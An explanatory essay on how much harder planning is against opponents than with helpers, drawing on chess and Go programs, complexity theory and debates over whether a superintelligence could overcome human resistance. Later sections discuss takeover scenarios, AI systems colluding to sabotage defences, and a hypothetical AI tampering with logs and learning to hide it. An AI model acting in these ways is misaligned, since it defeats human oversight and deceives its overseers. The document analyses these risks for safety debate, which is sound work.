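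Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. In 2018, DeepMind reported that its program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, a conventional program. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero had learned its evaluation by playing itself, and each of its evaluations took much more computation than Stockfish's.

Later chess programs play well without explicit search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a neural network with 270 million parameters that scores each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. *Stop Regressing* (2024) tested networks of the same design, trained with a better method, on 10,000 chess puzzles. They did about as well as AlphaZero did with 400 simulated lines of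 play per move.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project based on AlphaZero's methods, has built a similar network called BT4. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4 plays at grandmaster level using only the part of the network that suggests moves. It won all five games against a person rated above 2100, using a single pass through the network for each move. A player with that rating is strong but well below a grandmaster, so those games alone do not establish the claim.

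Most of the search now happens during training. The 270-million-parameter network learned from 15 billion move scores, each of which took Stockfish about a twentieth of a second to calculate. A single processor would have needed 8,864 days (about 24 years) to produce them. BT4 learned from games in which copies of the program searched before moving. This takes a lot of computation, but the developers do it only once, and the network can use the result in every later game.

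Search is also still useful. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls Stockfish 17, which combines alpha-beta search with a small neural network for evaluation, the strongest chess program of its time. In Go, the rating of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was more than 2,000 points lower when it played without looking ahead, though it was still nearly as strong as the program that beat the European champion in 2015.

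These programs win because they plan better than their opponents, who can't solve the game either. The theorems are about how hard it is to guarantee a result against perfect play. A town that could block the factory with one particular sequence of 20 legal moves is a threat only if someone there can find that sequence. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson says that robots trying to defeat humanity would only need better rules of thumb than people use, not a way to solve arbitrary NP problems.

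### Whether opposition still makes planning harder

The claim about harmful plans compares two tasks, so it matters whether approximation helps equally with both. In the games that Fortnow and colleagues studied, approximation helps much more when the other side is an opponent. If a helper chooses the other side's strategy, the planner only has to determine whether any pair of strategies wins, which is a yes-or-no question with nothing to approximate.

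| What the planner wants to know about its best result | With a helper | With an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| The exact value | NP-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| The value to within ten percentage points | NP-complete | Complete for promise-S₂P |
| The value to within 10% of itself | NP-complete | At least as hard as Π₂P, and in PSPACE |

In the middle row, most of the difference disappears. Suppose a planner had a fast method for every cooperative game of this kind. Because the cooperative problem is NP-complete, the same method could solve all the NP problems that come up in the 62,000 rounds of simulated play, so the planner could find a nearly optimal strategy against an opponent in polynomial time. Planning against an opponent would still take more computation, perhaps tens of thousands of times more, but the ratio would not grow exponentially with the size of the game.

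Approximation helps much less when cooperating agents observe different things. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein showed in 2003 that even finding a joint strategy within a fixed margin of the best is NEXP-hard. This result still concerns the hardest instances, and programs that play the cooking game *Overcooked* with people do well without solving them. Anyone who discounts the theorems about opponents because real plans are not worst cases has to discount this one too.

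Learned evaluations can also remove the extra search that an opponent requires. With a perfect evaluation, the planner in the ten-turn task makes 150 evaluations against an opponent. With a helper, it makes 150 if the helper chooses its own moves and 300 if the planner chooses for both. Any extra computation caused by opposition then has to come from learning the evaluation. Chess programs can learn from billions of positions because the rules are exact and a computer can play both sides. A firm has no such simulator for a hostile town. It may have records of earlier disputes, but it probably has more records of factories built without a dispute.

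Evaluations are never perfect in practice, and an opponent can make their errors matter more. Suppose an evaluation misjudges one position in 100, the errors are scattered at random, and a single error would ruin the plan. In the ten-turn task, the other side replies five times, so random replies have about a 5% chance of running into an error. An opponent with 30 possible replies each time has 150 chances to find an error, and at least one is available 78% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require an evaluation that misjudges only about one position in 2,900. A helper who could recognise the errors would avoid nearly all of them.

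In this model, planning against an opponent is still harder when both tasks are solved approximately, because the planner has to be right far more often. But the 78% risk assumes an opponent who spots every error the planner makes. If the opponent cannot tell which positions the planner has misjudged, their replies are no more harmful than random ones, and the risk falls to 5%.

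## The case that a capable enough planner escapes the cost

Opposition makes planning hardest when the opponent always finds the most damaging reply, but people often miss it. Some writers on AI safety conclude that an AI system far more capable than people would overcome their resistance without much trouble, even if planning against an equal is hard.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to work on superintelligent AI, argues this in *The Problem* using the chess program Stockfish. If a player puts an obstacle in Stockfish's way, the program immediately changes its plans to get around it. It captures pieces and limits its opponent's options because this helps it win, not out of hostility. MIRI expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to deal with human resistance in the physical world in the same way.

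### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI point out that they could not predict Stockfish's moves without playing at least as well as it does, but could easily predict that it would beat them (*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the more capable a program is, the less confident people can be about its exact actions and the more confident they can be about the outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He could not predict each turn, but he knew they would reach the airport.

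Chess ratings quantify such predictions. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable about a club player who overrates himself, applies this to a visiting master rated 2400. The club player thinks he has a 40% chance, which would require a rating of about 2330. With a rating of 1600, he could expect to score about 1%. The formula uses no information about how either of them plays. It works because results are mostly consistent across opponents, so someone who usually beats the club champion will usually beat the players the champion beats.

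The analogy is about who wins, however, and doesn't show how much computation winning takes. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay commented that a thermostat is like the friend in the car, because we can predict the room's temperature without being able to say when the heating will turn on. A thermostat does almost no computation, while Deep Blue needed an enormous amount to beat Kasparov. Predicting the winner also requires already knowing that one side is much stronger at the game, which in chess we know from a long record of results.

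### When many routes lead to the goal

Some people also argue that certain harmful goals are easy to plan for because many routes lead to them. One commenter on an AI safety forum thought this was true of killing everyone, because people can survive only within a narrow range of temperatures and pressures and need food they can digest.

Against a perfect opponent, the planner's chances depend on the share of courses that succeed, not their number. If 90% of the courses in the ten-turn task succeed, the planner has 531 trillion ways to reach its goal, but in the model with random outcomes a perfect opponent can almost always prevent it. If the planner could predict every reply, it would usually find a successful course on the first or second try. The argument that a planner has many routes to its goal is therefore strong only if the opponent is predictable or often makes mistakes.

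MIRI adds that a superintelligence could try many approaches at once and would need only one to work. If each attempt has a 5% chance and the attempts are independent, 50 of them give a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. Independence is a strong assumption. If the planner instead makes one attempt at a time, and each has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of failing in a way that exposes the planner and ends the effort, its chance of ever succeeding is only one in three, even with unlimited attempts.

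### The opponent as part of the environment

The formal version of the argument assumes the planner knows exactly how its opponent will respond. The opponent then acts like a machine that turns each of the planner's moves into a new situation, so finding the best response is an ordinary single-agent planning problem.

Suppose a firm chooses one of three sites for a factory, the town responds in one of three ways, and the firm then settles, waits or presses on. The three numbers in each cell are the firm's profits from settling, waiting and pressing on.

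| | Town petitions | Town sues | Town blocks the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 6, 4, 5 | 5, 3, 2 | 1, 5, 4 |
| Site B | 9, 7, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 6, 2, 4 |
| Site C | 7, 6, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 4 |

To find its minimax strategy, the firm takes the highest number in each cell, since it makes the last choice, and then the lowest of these in each row, since the town chooses the column. Site A guarantees 5, while sites B and C guarantee only 3. The firm may have to read all 27 numbers, although with alpha-beta pruning it could read only 11 if the order is lucky.

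Now suppose the firm knows that this town always petitions. It needs to read only the nine numbers in the first column, instead of between 11 and 27, and it chooses site B, which raises its profit from 5 to 9. If the town sues instead, the profit falls to 3. Even so, the prediction does not have to be very reliable. If the town will either petition or sue, site B has the higher average profit as long as the chance of a petition is above 40%.

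The same comparison for the ten-turn task shows where prediction saves the most. The table gives the smallest number of outcomes the planner has to examine.

| What the planner wants to establish | If the opponent may give any reply | If the planner knows every reply |
|---|---|---|
| That it can succeed | 24.3 million | 1 |
| That it cannot succeed | 24.3 million | 24.3 million |
| The best score it can get | 48.6 million | 24.3 million |

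A planner that can predict its opponent's replies needs far less computation to find a course of action that works, because it needs only one sequence of moves, as it would with a helper, instead of a strategy that covers every possible reply. If it wants the best possible score, prediction at most halves the work of a perfectly ordered search, though it saves far more work compared with a badly ordered one.

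The complexity class also changes when the planner can predict the opponent. Deciding whether White can force checkmate on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete. If Black follows a known program that uses only polynomial memory, the problem is in PSPACE, like the helpmate problem, because a computer can guess White's moves and run the program to get Black's replies. The planner's problem is still hard in the worst case, but no harder than planning with help.

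### Opponents that have no easy best response

An opponent can react to what the planner does and still be predictable. Suppose the firm chooses between two roads each day, and the town always blocks the one it used the day before. The firm only has to remember yesterday's road and take the other one. It then receives 8 loads one day and 6 the next, for an average of 7, whereas its minimax strategy would bring in 5.

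Keeping track of such opponents becomes harder as their number grows. If each resident can be in one of ten moods, and each mood leads to a fixed reaction, the firm can plan against one resident by considering ten situations. With 20 residents, there are 10²⁰ combinations of moods. Itzhak Gilboa showed in 1988 that a computer can find the best response to a fixed number of such opponents in a repeated game in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard if the number of opponents can grow.

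In 1994, Vicki Knoblauch proved that some opponents have no computable best response, meaning that no program can play optimally against them. Her opponents were programs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide again and again whether to cooperate. An invented game shows how a best response can be impossible to compute. The opponent goes through an endless list of computer programs and asks the planner to bet on whether each will ever stop. Betting that a program will stop costs a small fee. Betting that it won't is free, but the opponent keeps running the program in the background and imposes a heavy fine if it ever stops. The best response is to bet correctly every time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

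These results are unlikely to protect anyone in practice, because people do not behave like endless lists of programs, and a good response is enough for a planner. People's ability to learn is a more serious limit, and it is why Garrido-Merchán calls treating other agents as part of the environment an analogy, not a theorem. If the residents notice that the firm alternates between the roads, they can block whichever road is next. The firm then alternates between 2 and 4 loads a day, an average of 3, which is worse than if it had never tried to predict them.

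### How well programs predict people

Chess provides the most detailed evidence on how predictable people are, because websites have recorded billions of games. The Maia programs are designed to choose the move that a person of a given rating would play, including mistakes. The first version, from 2020, used a separate neural network for each range of ratings. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3, a single network that receives both players' ratings, the current position and the seven before it. They trained it on fast games played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025.

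The researchers tested Maia-3 on 884,049 positions from games played in 2022. They excluded the first ten moves of each game, which a program can easily memorise, and all positions after a player first had less than 30 seconds left. Maia-3 predicted the exact move 57.1% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 52.0% for Maia-2. Since players have at least 20 legal moves on average, a random guess would be right at most about 5% of the time.

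A 57.1% chance of predicting each reply correctly is good for a single move but too low for a long plan, because all five replies in a ten-turn task would match the predictions only about 6% of the time. A planner would have to prepare for several likely replies at each turn or plan again after seeing each reply. If it prepared for three replies each time, it would cover 243 lines instead of 24.3 million.

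Better models may not help much, because people are partly unpredictable even to someone who knows them well. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that the best possible accuracy in predicting amateur chess players' moves is far below 100%, since the same player does not always make the same move in the same position. *Matilda* (2026) reports that adapting the original Maia to one player improved its accuracy by only four or five percentage points and required at least 5,000 of that player's games. A newer method can predict an individual's moves from about 20 games.

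A planner may also not need to predict an opponent's exact reply if it can estimate how likely a mistake is. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two versions of a network based on Maia-3's design and gave only one of them the players' clock times. This information improved its accuracy in predicting moves by only 0.73 percentage points overall, but by 2.45 points when players had less than 5% of their time left. In such positions, people made serious mistakes on 11.6% of their moves, compared with 11.4% of the moves generated by the network with clock times and 9.5% of those generated by the other. The network with clock times could therefore estimate quite accurately how often players in time trouble make serious mistakes, even though it often could not predict their exact move.

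Other researchers have tried to predict human choices more generally. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model they had further trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. In some experiments, participants chose repeatedly between options with unknown payouts, and in others they did memory tasks. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than models psychologists had designed for each task. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), it also did better than existing models on some tasks not in its training data.

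Centaur's critics mostly dispute what it explains. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns, but accepts that Centaur appears to predict some participants' decisions well. Neither criticism would matter to a planner who only needs to predict behaviour. A bigger concern for that planner is that all of Centaur's data come from experiments, and people may behave differently in a real dispute.

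Predictions like these do not seem to take much computation. A version of Maia-3 with only 5 million parameters was right 55.4% of the time. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, in which a language model writes short programs that predict people's choices, and reports that the programs matched or exceeded Centaur. The review also lists successors to Centaur that learn from social surveys, behavioural science literature and social media instead of controlled experiments alone.

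Data may be the greater difficulty. Dziwniel and Lu's training set contained 1.8 billion chess positions, while a firm might have records of a few dozen disputes with towns like this one. The people in these datasets were also not trying to be unpredictable. Developers use the chess models for sparring partners, coaching and detecting cheats, so tests of the models do not show how well they would predict people who knew an opponent was using them.

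### What a lead over an opponent costs

Chess programs such as Stockfish beat people without modelling the particular person they are playing, because they search further and evaluate positions more accurately. They need enough computation to play better than that person, but they don't need extra computation to predict what that person will do.

Andy Jones measured this cost in 2021 with programs that had learned Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Until play was close to perfect, ten times as much training computation added about 500 rating points. A program with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time. Jones noted that results are similar in a simple model where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. In this model, a planner needs 99 times its opponent's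 computation to win 99% of the time.

In Hex, at least, staying ahead of a particular opponent took roughly the same multiple of that opponent's computation on boards of different sizes. The computation needed for perfect play, which guarantees a win against any opponent, increased about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. This supports the view that capable planners avoid much of the extra computation that opposition requires.

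More recent results from chess suggest a less favourable rate. Monroe and colleagues compared several networks that choose a move without searching ahead. Among three networks of the same design, the largest used 30 times as much computation per move as the smallest, and its rating was about 255 points higher. At that rate, a 400-point lead (an expected score of 91%) would require about 200 times the opponent's computation, compared with about six times at the rate Jones found. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Jones measured computation during training and Monroe and colleagues measured it during play.

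Better methods can matter more than additional computation. Monroe and colleagues' own network was rated about 75 points above the largest of those three, while using about one fifty-sixth of its computation per move. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* doubts that such improvements are always available. It argues that many problems have no solution vastly more efficient than the ones people already use, so a greater intelligence could not find one.

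Staying ahead of human opponents also gets easier with time, because computers improve much faster than people do. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, observes that chess programs now beat everyone even when they run on a laptop. Such a program may still do thousands of times more computation than it would need with a cooperative partner, but the total is so small that nobody would notice. Opposition can therefore stop being a practical obstacle for a planner even if the ratio between the two tasks doesn't shrink. It is uncertain how far the chess example applies to disputes with people, because nobody has an exact simulator for those disputes.

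### Few replies and fast moves

A planner can also make the opposition easier to plan for by choosing actions that leave the opponent few useful replies, as a chess player does by giving a series of checks. A firm might apply for a kind of permit that residents can challenge on only three grounds. Suppose that at each of its five turns, only 5 of the firm's 30 possible moves limit the town to three replies. If the firm considers only those moves, there are 15⁵ = 759,375 possible courses instead of 590 trillion. But it gives up five-sixths of its options at each turn, and the remaining moves may not allow a strategy that works.

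The other way is to act before the opponent can respond. In the ten-turn task, the town replies after each of the firm's five moves. If the town could reply only once, after the fifth move, the firm's strategy would have to cover 30 lines instead of 24.3 million. If the town could reply twice, the strategy would have to cover 900. The leader in Stackelberg planning has the same advantage.

MIRI puts great weight on speed. It asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Each week, every scientist would do about 200 years of thinking. MIRI concedes that they could not develop technology 10,000 times faster, because experiments and construction take time. It expects them to run fewer slow tests by relying on careful planning and simulation, as the designers of space probes do, and to prefer very small machinery,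 which can act much faster than people.

Acting faster removes some of the opponent's possible replies, but thinking faster only gives the planner more computation for dealing with the same replies. With 30 moves at each turn, even a perfectly ordered search grows about 5.5 times larger with every additional turn, so 10,000 times as much computation lets the planner look only about five turns further ahead. Thinking faster also doesn't shorten physical steps such as waiting for the concrete in a factory's foundations to set, and the town can use that time to respond.

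Putting people under time pressure seems to make their replies worse. Dziwniel and Lu compared chess players' moves with the best moves Stockfish could find. The players' moves were worse by an average of 0.6 pawns when they had more than half their time left, and by 1.36 pawns when they had less than 5% left. Positions late in a game are different, which could explain part of the increase. However, the players' moves did not become harder to predict. The network that had clock times as input predicted 59% of moves correctly when players were nearly out of time and 55% when they had plenty.

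### The defenders have to plan too

People who want to stop a harmful plan also face an opponent. In the ten-turn task, a town that wants to be certain of stopping the firm needs an answer to every move the firm might make, so its strategy, like the firm's, has to cover 24.3 million lines. Having to consider every reply therefore favours whichever side can compute more or plan more efficiently.

MIRI thinks people defending against a superintelligence would be in a worse position than a chess player, who can see all the pieces and knows how they move. They could anticipate a hundred ways it might attack and still have covered only a tiny part of what it could do. If it can also choose when to begin, they have to prepare before they know what the attack will be, as designers of security protocols do.

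However, some measures work against many plans at once, so defenders do not always need a separate answer to each attack. One example is MIRI's main policy proposal, which is for governments to build an "off switch", meaning the monitoring and legal powers needed to shut down advanced AI projects everywhere. This would not require anyone to foresee what a superintelligence would do, but MIRI stresses that the switch would have to reach far enough and that governments would have to use it soon enough.

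The defenders may also become more capable. Some critics of MIRI's argument expect AI systems about as capable as people to exist for several years before far more capable ones do, and people could use the earlier systems for defence. In Jones's simple model, the planner's chance of winning depends only on the ratio between the two sides' computation, so it would stay the same if both sides had ten times as much.

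## The case that capability lowers the cost without removing it

Some writers accept that AI systems will far surpass people at many tasks but doubt that one of them could easily overcome human resistance. They point to limits on how far ahead anyone can usefully plan and to the tools defenders will have by then. Experiments with Go programs also show that a planner far stronger than any person can still have faults an opponent can exploit.

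### Long plans in an unpredictable world

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue against the idea that an AI system could win control by out-planning humanity. They use "3-dimensional chess" to mean strategies too elaborate for people to follow. They assume AI systems will eventually do far better than today's people in many fields. But people will have AI tools by then, so Barak and Edelman consider a contest between a system with long-term goals and people whose tools have only short-term goals.

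The essay calls a goal short-term if people can judge its result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a game of chess. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over a decade or taking over the world, requires planning over years and across many people. The essay argues that AI systems could take control only if those with long-term goals were much more powerful than the rest in several important fields. It makes six claims that cast doubt on whether this would happen.

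1. Better information processing brings diminishing returns as the planning horizon gets longer.
2. Researchers may be able to extract powerful short-term modules from a system with long-term goals.
3. Data and computation may put hard limits on performance, so a system could not keep improving just by rewriting its own code.
4. When a program learns from rewards, the useful signal may shrink exponentially with the number of steps before the reward arrives.
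5. Developers will therefore train some powerful systems on short-term objectives.
6. Such training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal is correlated with the short-term objective or causally related to it.

The first claim is the most relevant to planning against opponents. Barak and Edelman compare strategy to weather forecasting, where elaborate models beat simple rules over days but lose that advantage over longer periods. Suppose that small errors in a firm's picture of a town double every week. A planner whose initial errors are 1,000 times smaller can predict only about ten weeks further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

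A chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every reply, and the only full explanation may be an exponentially large tree of moves. Barak and Edelman expect such strategies to be much less useful outside games, where chance events and large numbers of people make later moves unpredictable. If they are right, a planner facing opposition has little reason to search ten turns ahead when it cannot foresee anything after the third. Less computation would then be worth using against opponents, but a planner with 10,000 times as much computation would also gain little from the extra.

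Barak and Edelman take their evidence about people from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and members of parliament about 0.7. Doctors scored about 1.2 above average but earned a third as much as the executives. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

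This evidence is weak, as several commenters on the essay noticed. Companies choose executives for several qualities at once, which would keep the average score moderate even if intelligence helped at every level. In the same data, executives' scores rise with company size, from 5.8 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 at the largest. The scores of Swedish conscripts also cannot show what a system far outside the human range could do.

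### Objections to the essay, and the answers

One critic objected to the comparison with chaotic systems such as the weather, because weather varies within fixed limits while wealth and technology can keep growing for a very long time. A planner that cannot predict next year's events can still accumulate money and knowledge that will help whatever happens. Barak answered that a simple rule captures this kind of growth about as well as a complicated one, and that everything else is noise in the long run. The critic replied that events unfold on many timescales at once, so a planner can start with the slow changes and work back to what it should do now.

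Neither of them expects a planner to succeed by foreseeing every reply. Accumulating resources that are useful against any reply requires little search, which supports the view that opposition adds little computation for a capable planner. But defenders start with nearly all of these resources and can accumulate more.

Another objection is that a planner may need only one long plan, or none. One reader pointed out that an AI system needs only one elaborate strategy that works, so the essay would have to show that none exists. Another commenter expected a superintelligence to avoid elaborate strategies and make short, simple plans in the fields where it is strongest. This is a serious problem for Barak and Edelman, because they expect AI systems to surpass people at engineering and hacking, which they count as short-term work.

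Their defence is that people would have the same abilities through their tools. In computer security, Barak expected both sides to keep using AI to look for flaws, one to exploit them and the other to fix them. Chess offers some support for this defence. Teams of a person and a program could consistently beat programs in the 1990s and 2000s. Today the person would probably contribute nothing, but a person who plays whatever Stockfish recommends is still as hard to beat as Stockfish. The outcome therefore depends on whether the defenders have a comparable program and can trust its advice.

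The other claims are partly about whether people will have such tools. Barak and Edelman cite Stockfish's developers taking ideas from AlphaZero as an example of extraction. One commenter doubted that this counts, since nobody has shown how to separate short-term abilities from long-term goals in general. The claim about rewards follows from simple arithmetic. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a program gets through ten steps 35% of the time, but 100 steps only about once in 37,600 attempts.

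Progress since 2022 has weakened that argument. According to the essay, learning from rewards had achieved little outside games, but developers now use it widely to train language models in programming and mathematics. The research organisation METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that the length of task the best systems can complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024. By May 2026 that length had reached at least 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks can measure reliably. This is still far from the years of planning that the essay discusses.

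To support the claim about short-term training, Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker takes in about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while a future system might train on a trillion. That is half a million years of reading, although the essay says five million. They infer that such a system will acquire most of its abilities in training rather than on the job. Their example for the last claim is GPT-3, which learned to predict one word at a time. A system whose goal was to make its whole text predictable could repeat "blah" forever, since the next word would be obvious after the first few. GPT-3 does not do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

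Critics replied that long-term goals could arise by accident. Suppose an AI system writes code and tampers with the logs to make the code look good. If developers discover this weeks later and train the system to stop, it may learn either not to tamper or to tamper only in ways nobody will discover. In the second case, training on short tasks has taught it to plan over a longer period. One commenter guessed about a 40% chance of serious trouble of this kind if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

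That would undermine the defenders too, because the tools they rely on might help the system they are trying to contain. In response, Barak proposed giving each system its own measurable job. For example, one could write code and another could look for bugs in it. The commenter was fairly optimistic about this approach, but unsure how well it would work once the systems knew much more than the people overseeing them. He compared those people to laypeople judging an argument between senior engineers who care only about looking good that day.

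### When the defenders have advanced technology too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applied similar reasoning to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts his reply with comments. In one ending of the scenario, a superintelligence kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI system gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029.

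Buterin discusses biological attack, hacking and persuasion. Against an engineered disease, he estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by 3 and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. People can install such defences without knowing what the attack will be. He concedes that a biological war would still be extremely dangerous, but argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI system that already holds a powerful position.

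Having several defences lowers a plan's chance of success, but does not necessarily make the plan much harder to find. A plan that has to get past four independent defences, and beats each 80% of the time, succeeds only 41% of the time. Now suppose the planner has to search for methods, and one method in 1,000 beats any given defence. The planner needs about 4,000 tries in total if it can work on each defence separately, but about a trillion if a single method has to beat all four. Defences therefore add most to the search when the planner cannot deal with them one at a time.

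Buterin expects defenders to eventually have the advantage in computer security, because developers with the same bug-finding systems as attackers could fix bugs before releasing their software. *AI 2027* imagines 100 million superintelligent AI copies working at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin argues that if they could not write secure code for critical systems, that would be a reason to doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes. To protect people from manipulation, he wants each person to have an AI assistant loyal to them and only slightly less capable than the system trying to persuade them.

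According to Buterin, these defences work only if the leading AI system does not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security and cannot disable their defences all at once by hacking. It also must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody tries to prepare.

Kokotajlo agrees that a rival AI system on humanity's side could prepare defences against any particular attack, but he doubts that a strong enough rival would exist. He expects power to concentrate in one or two companies and thinks even a six-month lead might be decisive. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of each other, but he expects making a system safe to set a company back by more than that. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thinks a six-month gap would matter less, because building physical infrastructure takes years even for a very capable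 system.

How much a six-month lead helps depends on the pace of progress. In Andy Jones's simple model, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total computation. If effective computation doubles every seven months, a six-month lead gives the leader 1.8 times as much as its opponent, and the leader wins 64% of the time. If it doubles every month, the leader has 64 times as much and wins 98% of the time. Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume that AI research will accelerate dramatically once AI systems do most of it, which would make a short lead much more valuable.

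Abram Demski raised a problem that applies however large the lead is. In the scenario, the defensive technology would have to come from the AI systems, and the best of them are working together against people. They could fail to produce the defences that would stop them, or produce poor versions. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list the 50 most promising defences independently, so that people would be suspicious if an AI system left out a good one. Kokotajlo expected this to fail because people would disagree about whether an omission was sabotage or an ordinary difference of opinion.

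Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that defences would arrive in time even without sabotage. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, if defensive uses of AI are supposed to stay ahead of harmful ones.

Buterin's argument is strongest in a world with several AI systems of similar ability, at least one of which is reliably on people's side. His critics mostly dispute that such a world is likely, and object less to his claim that advanced defences would make an attack harder there.

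### The Go program that lost to a bad player

Defenders might also beat a stronger planner without matching its general ability. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

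The attacking program plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by inducing serious blunders. In its most successful attack, KataGo's stones form a large ring around some of the attacker's stones, and KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

KataGo beats every person, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. A rating formula cannot describe these results, because it gives each player a single number and is based on the assumption that a stronger player is stronger against everyone. Predictions that a superintelligence would win because it is generally more capable rely on the same assumption. The assumption normally holds in games, but it fails here because the attacker was looking for one particular opponent's faults.

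People can use the method without a computer's help. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2023 that one of the researchers, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine, beat a version of KataGo in 14 of 15 games. The attacker program also won about 6% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either. A player as weak as the attacker would normally have no chance against these programs.

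More search reduced KataGo's losses only slowly. When it examined about ten million lines of play for each move, roughly 2,400 times as many as in the main test, it still lost about 72% of its games. The fault was in KataGo's evaluation of positions, which guides the search. Such errors matter far more if an opponent can find them, and a real opponent did find them in KataGo, even though it is a very strong player.

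Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained on games against their attack still had the weakness. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly by training a new attacker against each improved program.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness | 91% |
| Repeated rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training | 81% |
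| Replacing the usual kind of neural network with a different design | 78% |

Some defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. The programs had learned to recognise the examples they were shown but not the general idea, which a person grasps after seeing a game or two.

Such a fault should be easy to fix in Go, because a program can play millions of practice games, which a planner dealing with people cannot do. A planner's wins against ordinary opponents therefore do not show how much more computation it would need to be safe from opponents who study it, and nobody knows how much would be enough for KataGo.

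However, the attackers had advantages that people resisting a plan would usually lack. They could play against KataGo as often as they liked and use a copy of it to predict its replies, and it did not learn from its defeats. A town gets few chances to test a hostile planner, and may not get another after a failed attempt. An AI system's developers are better placed, because they have a copy and can look for faults before they let the system act.

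The same weakness could help a harmful planner. If defenders rely on AI systems to guard their networks or detect manipulation, the planner can search those systems for faults, and it may find them with much less computation than the defenders used to train the systems. As in the Go experiments, the advantage would go to whichever side can study the other without being studied itself.

### Many opponents who learn

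Most disputes also involve more than one opponent. If ten residents can each respond in five ways, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations of responses to a single step. Over five rounds, there are about 9 × 10³⁴ possible sequences of responses, compared with 3,125 for one resident.

Predicting each resident helps less than it would with a single opponent, because the chance of getting at least one person wrong grows with the number of people. If the firm predicts each person correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it predicts all ten correctly only 35% of the time. If the residents learn how the firm thinks and its accuracy for each person falls to 80%, it predicts all ten correctly only 11% of the time.

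A fixed opponent becomes easier to predict as the planner collects more data, but old data about people who are learning can mislead it. These people are also learning about each other, so their behaviour may keep changing even if the firm does nothing new. Garrido-Merchán discusses theorems showing that, when each player adapts without knowing what the others want, no process can in general be relied on to reach a Nash equilibrium. So the firm cannot count on the town settling into a stable pattern it could learn.

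A crowd can also search for a plan's weaknesses in parallel. Suppose each resident has a 1% chance of discovering that the factory's permit is invalid. If 1,000 residents look independently, the chance that at least one notices is more than 99.99%, and that person can then tell the rest. Similarly, a computer had to find KataGo's weakness, but once the researchers published it, any good player could use it.

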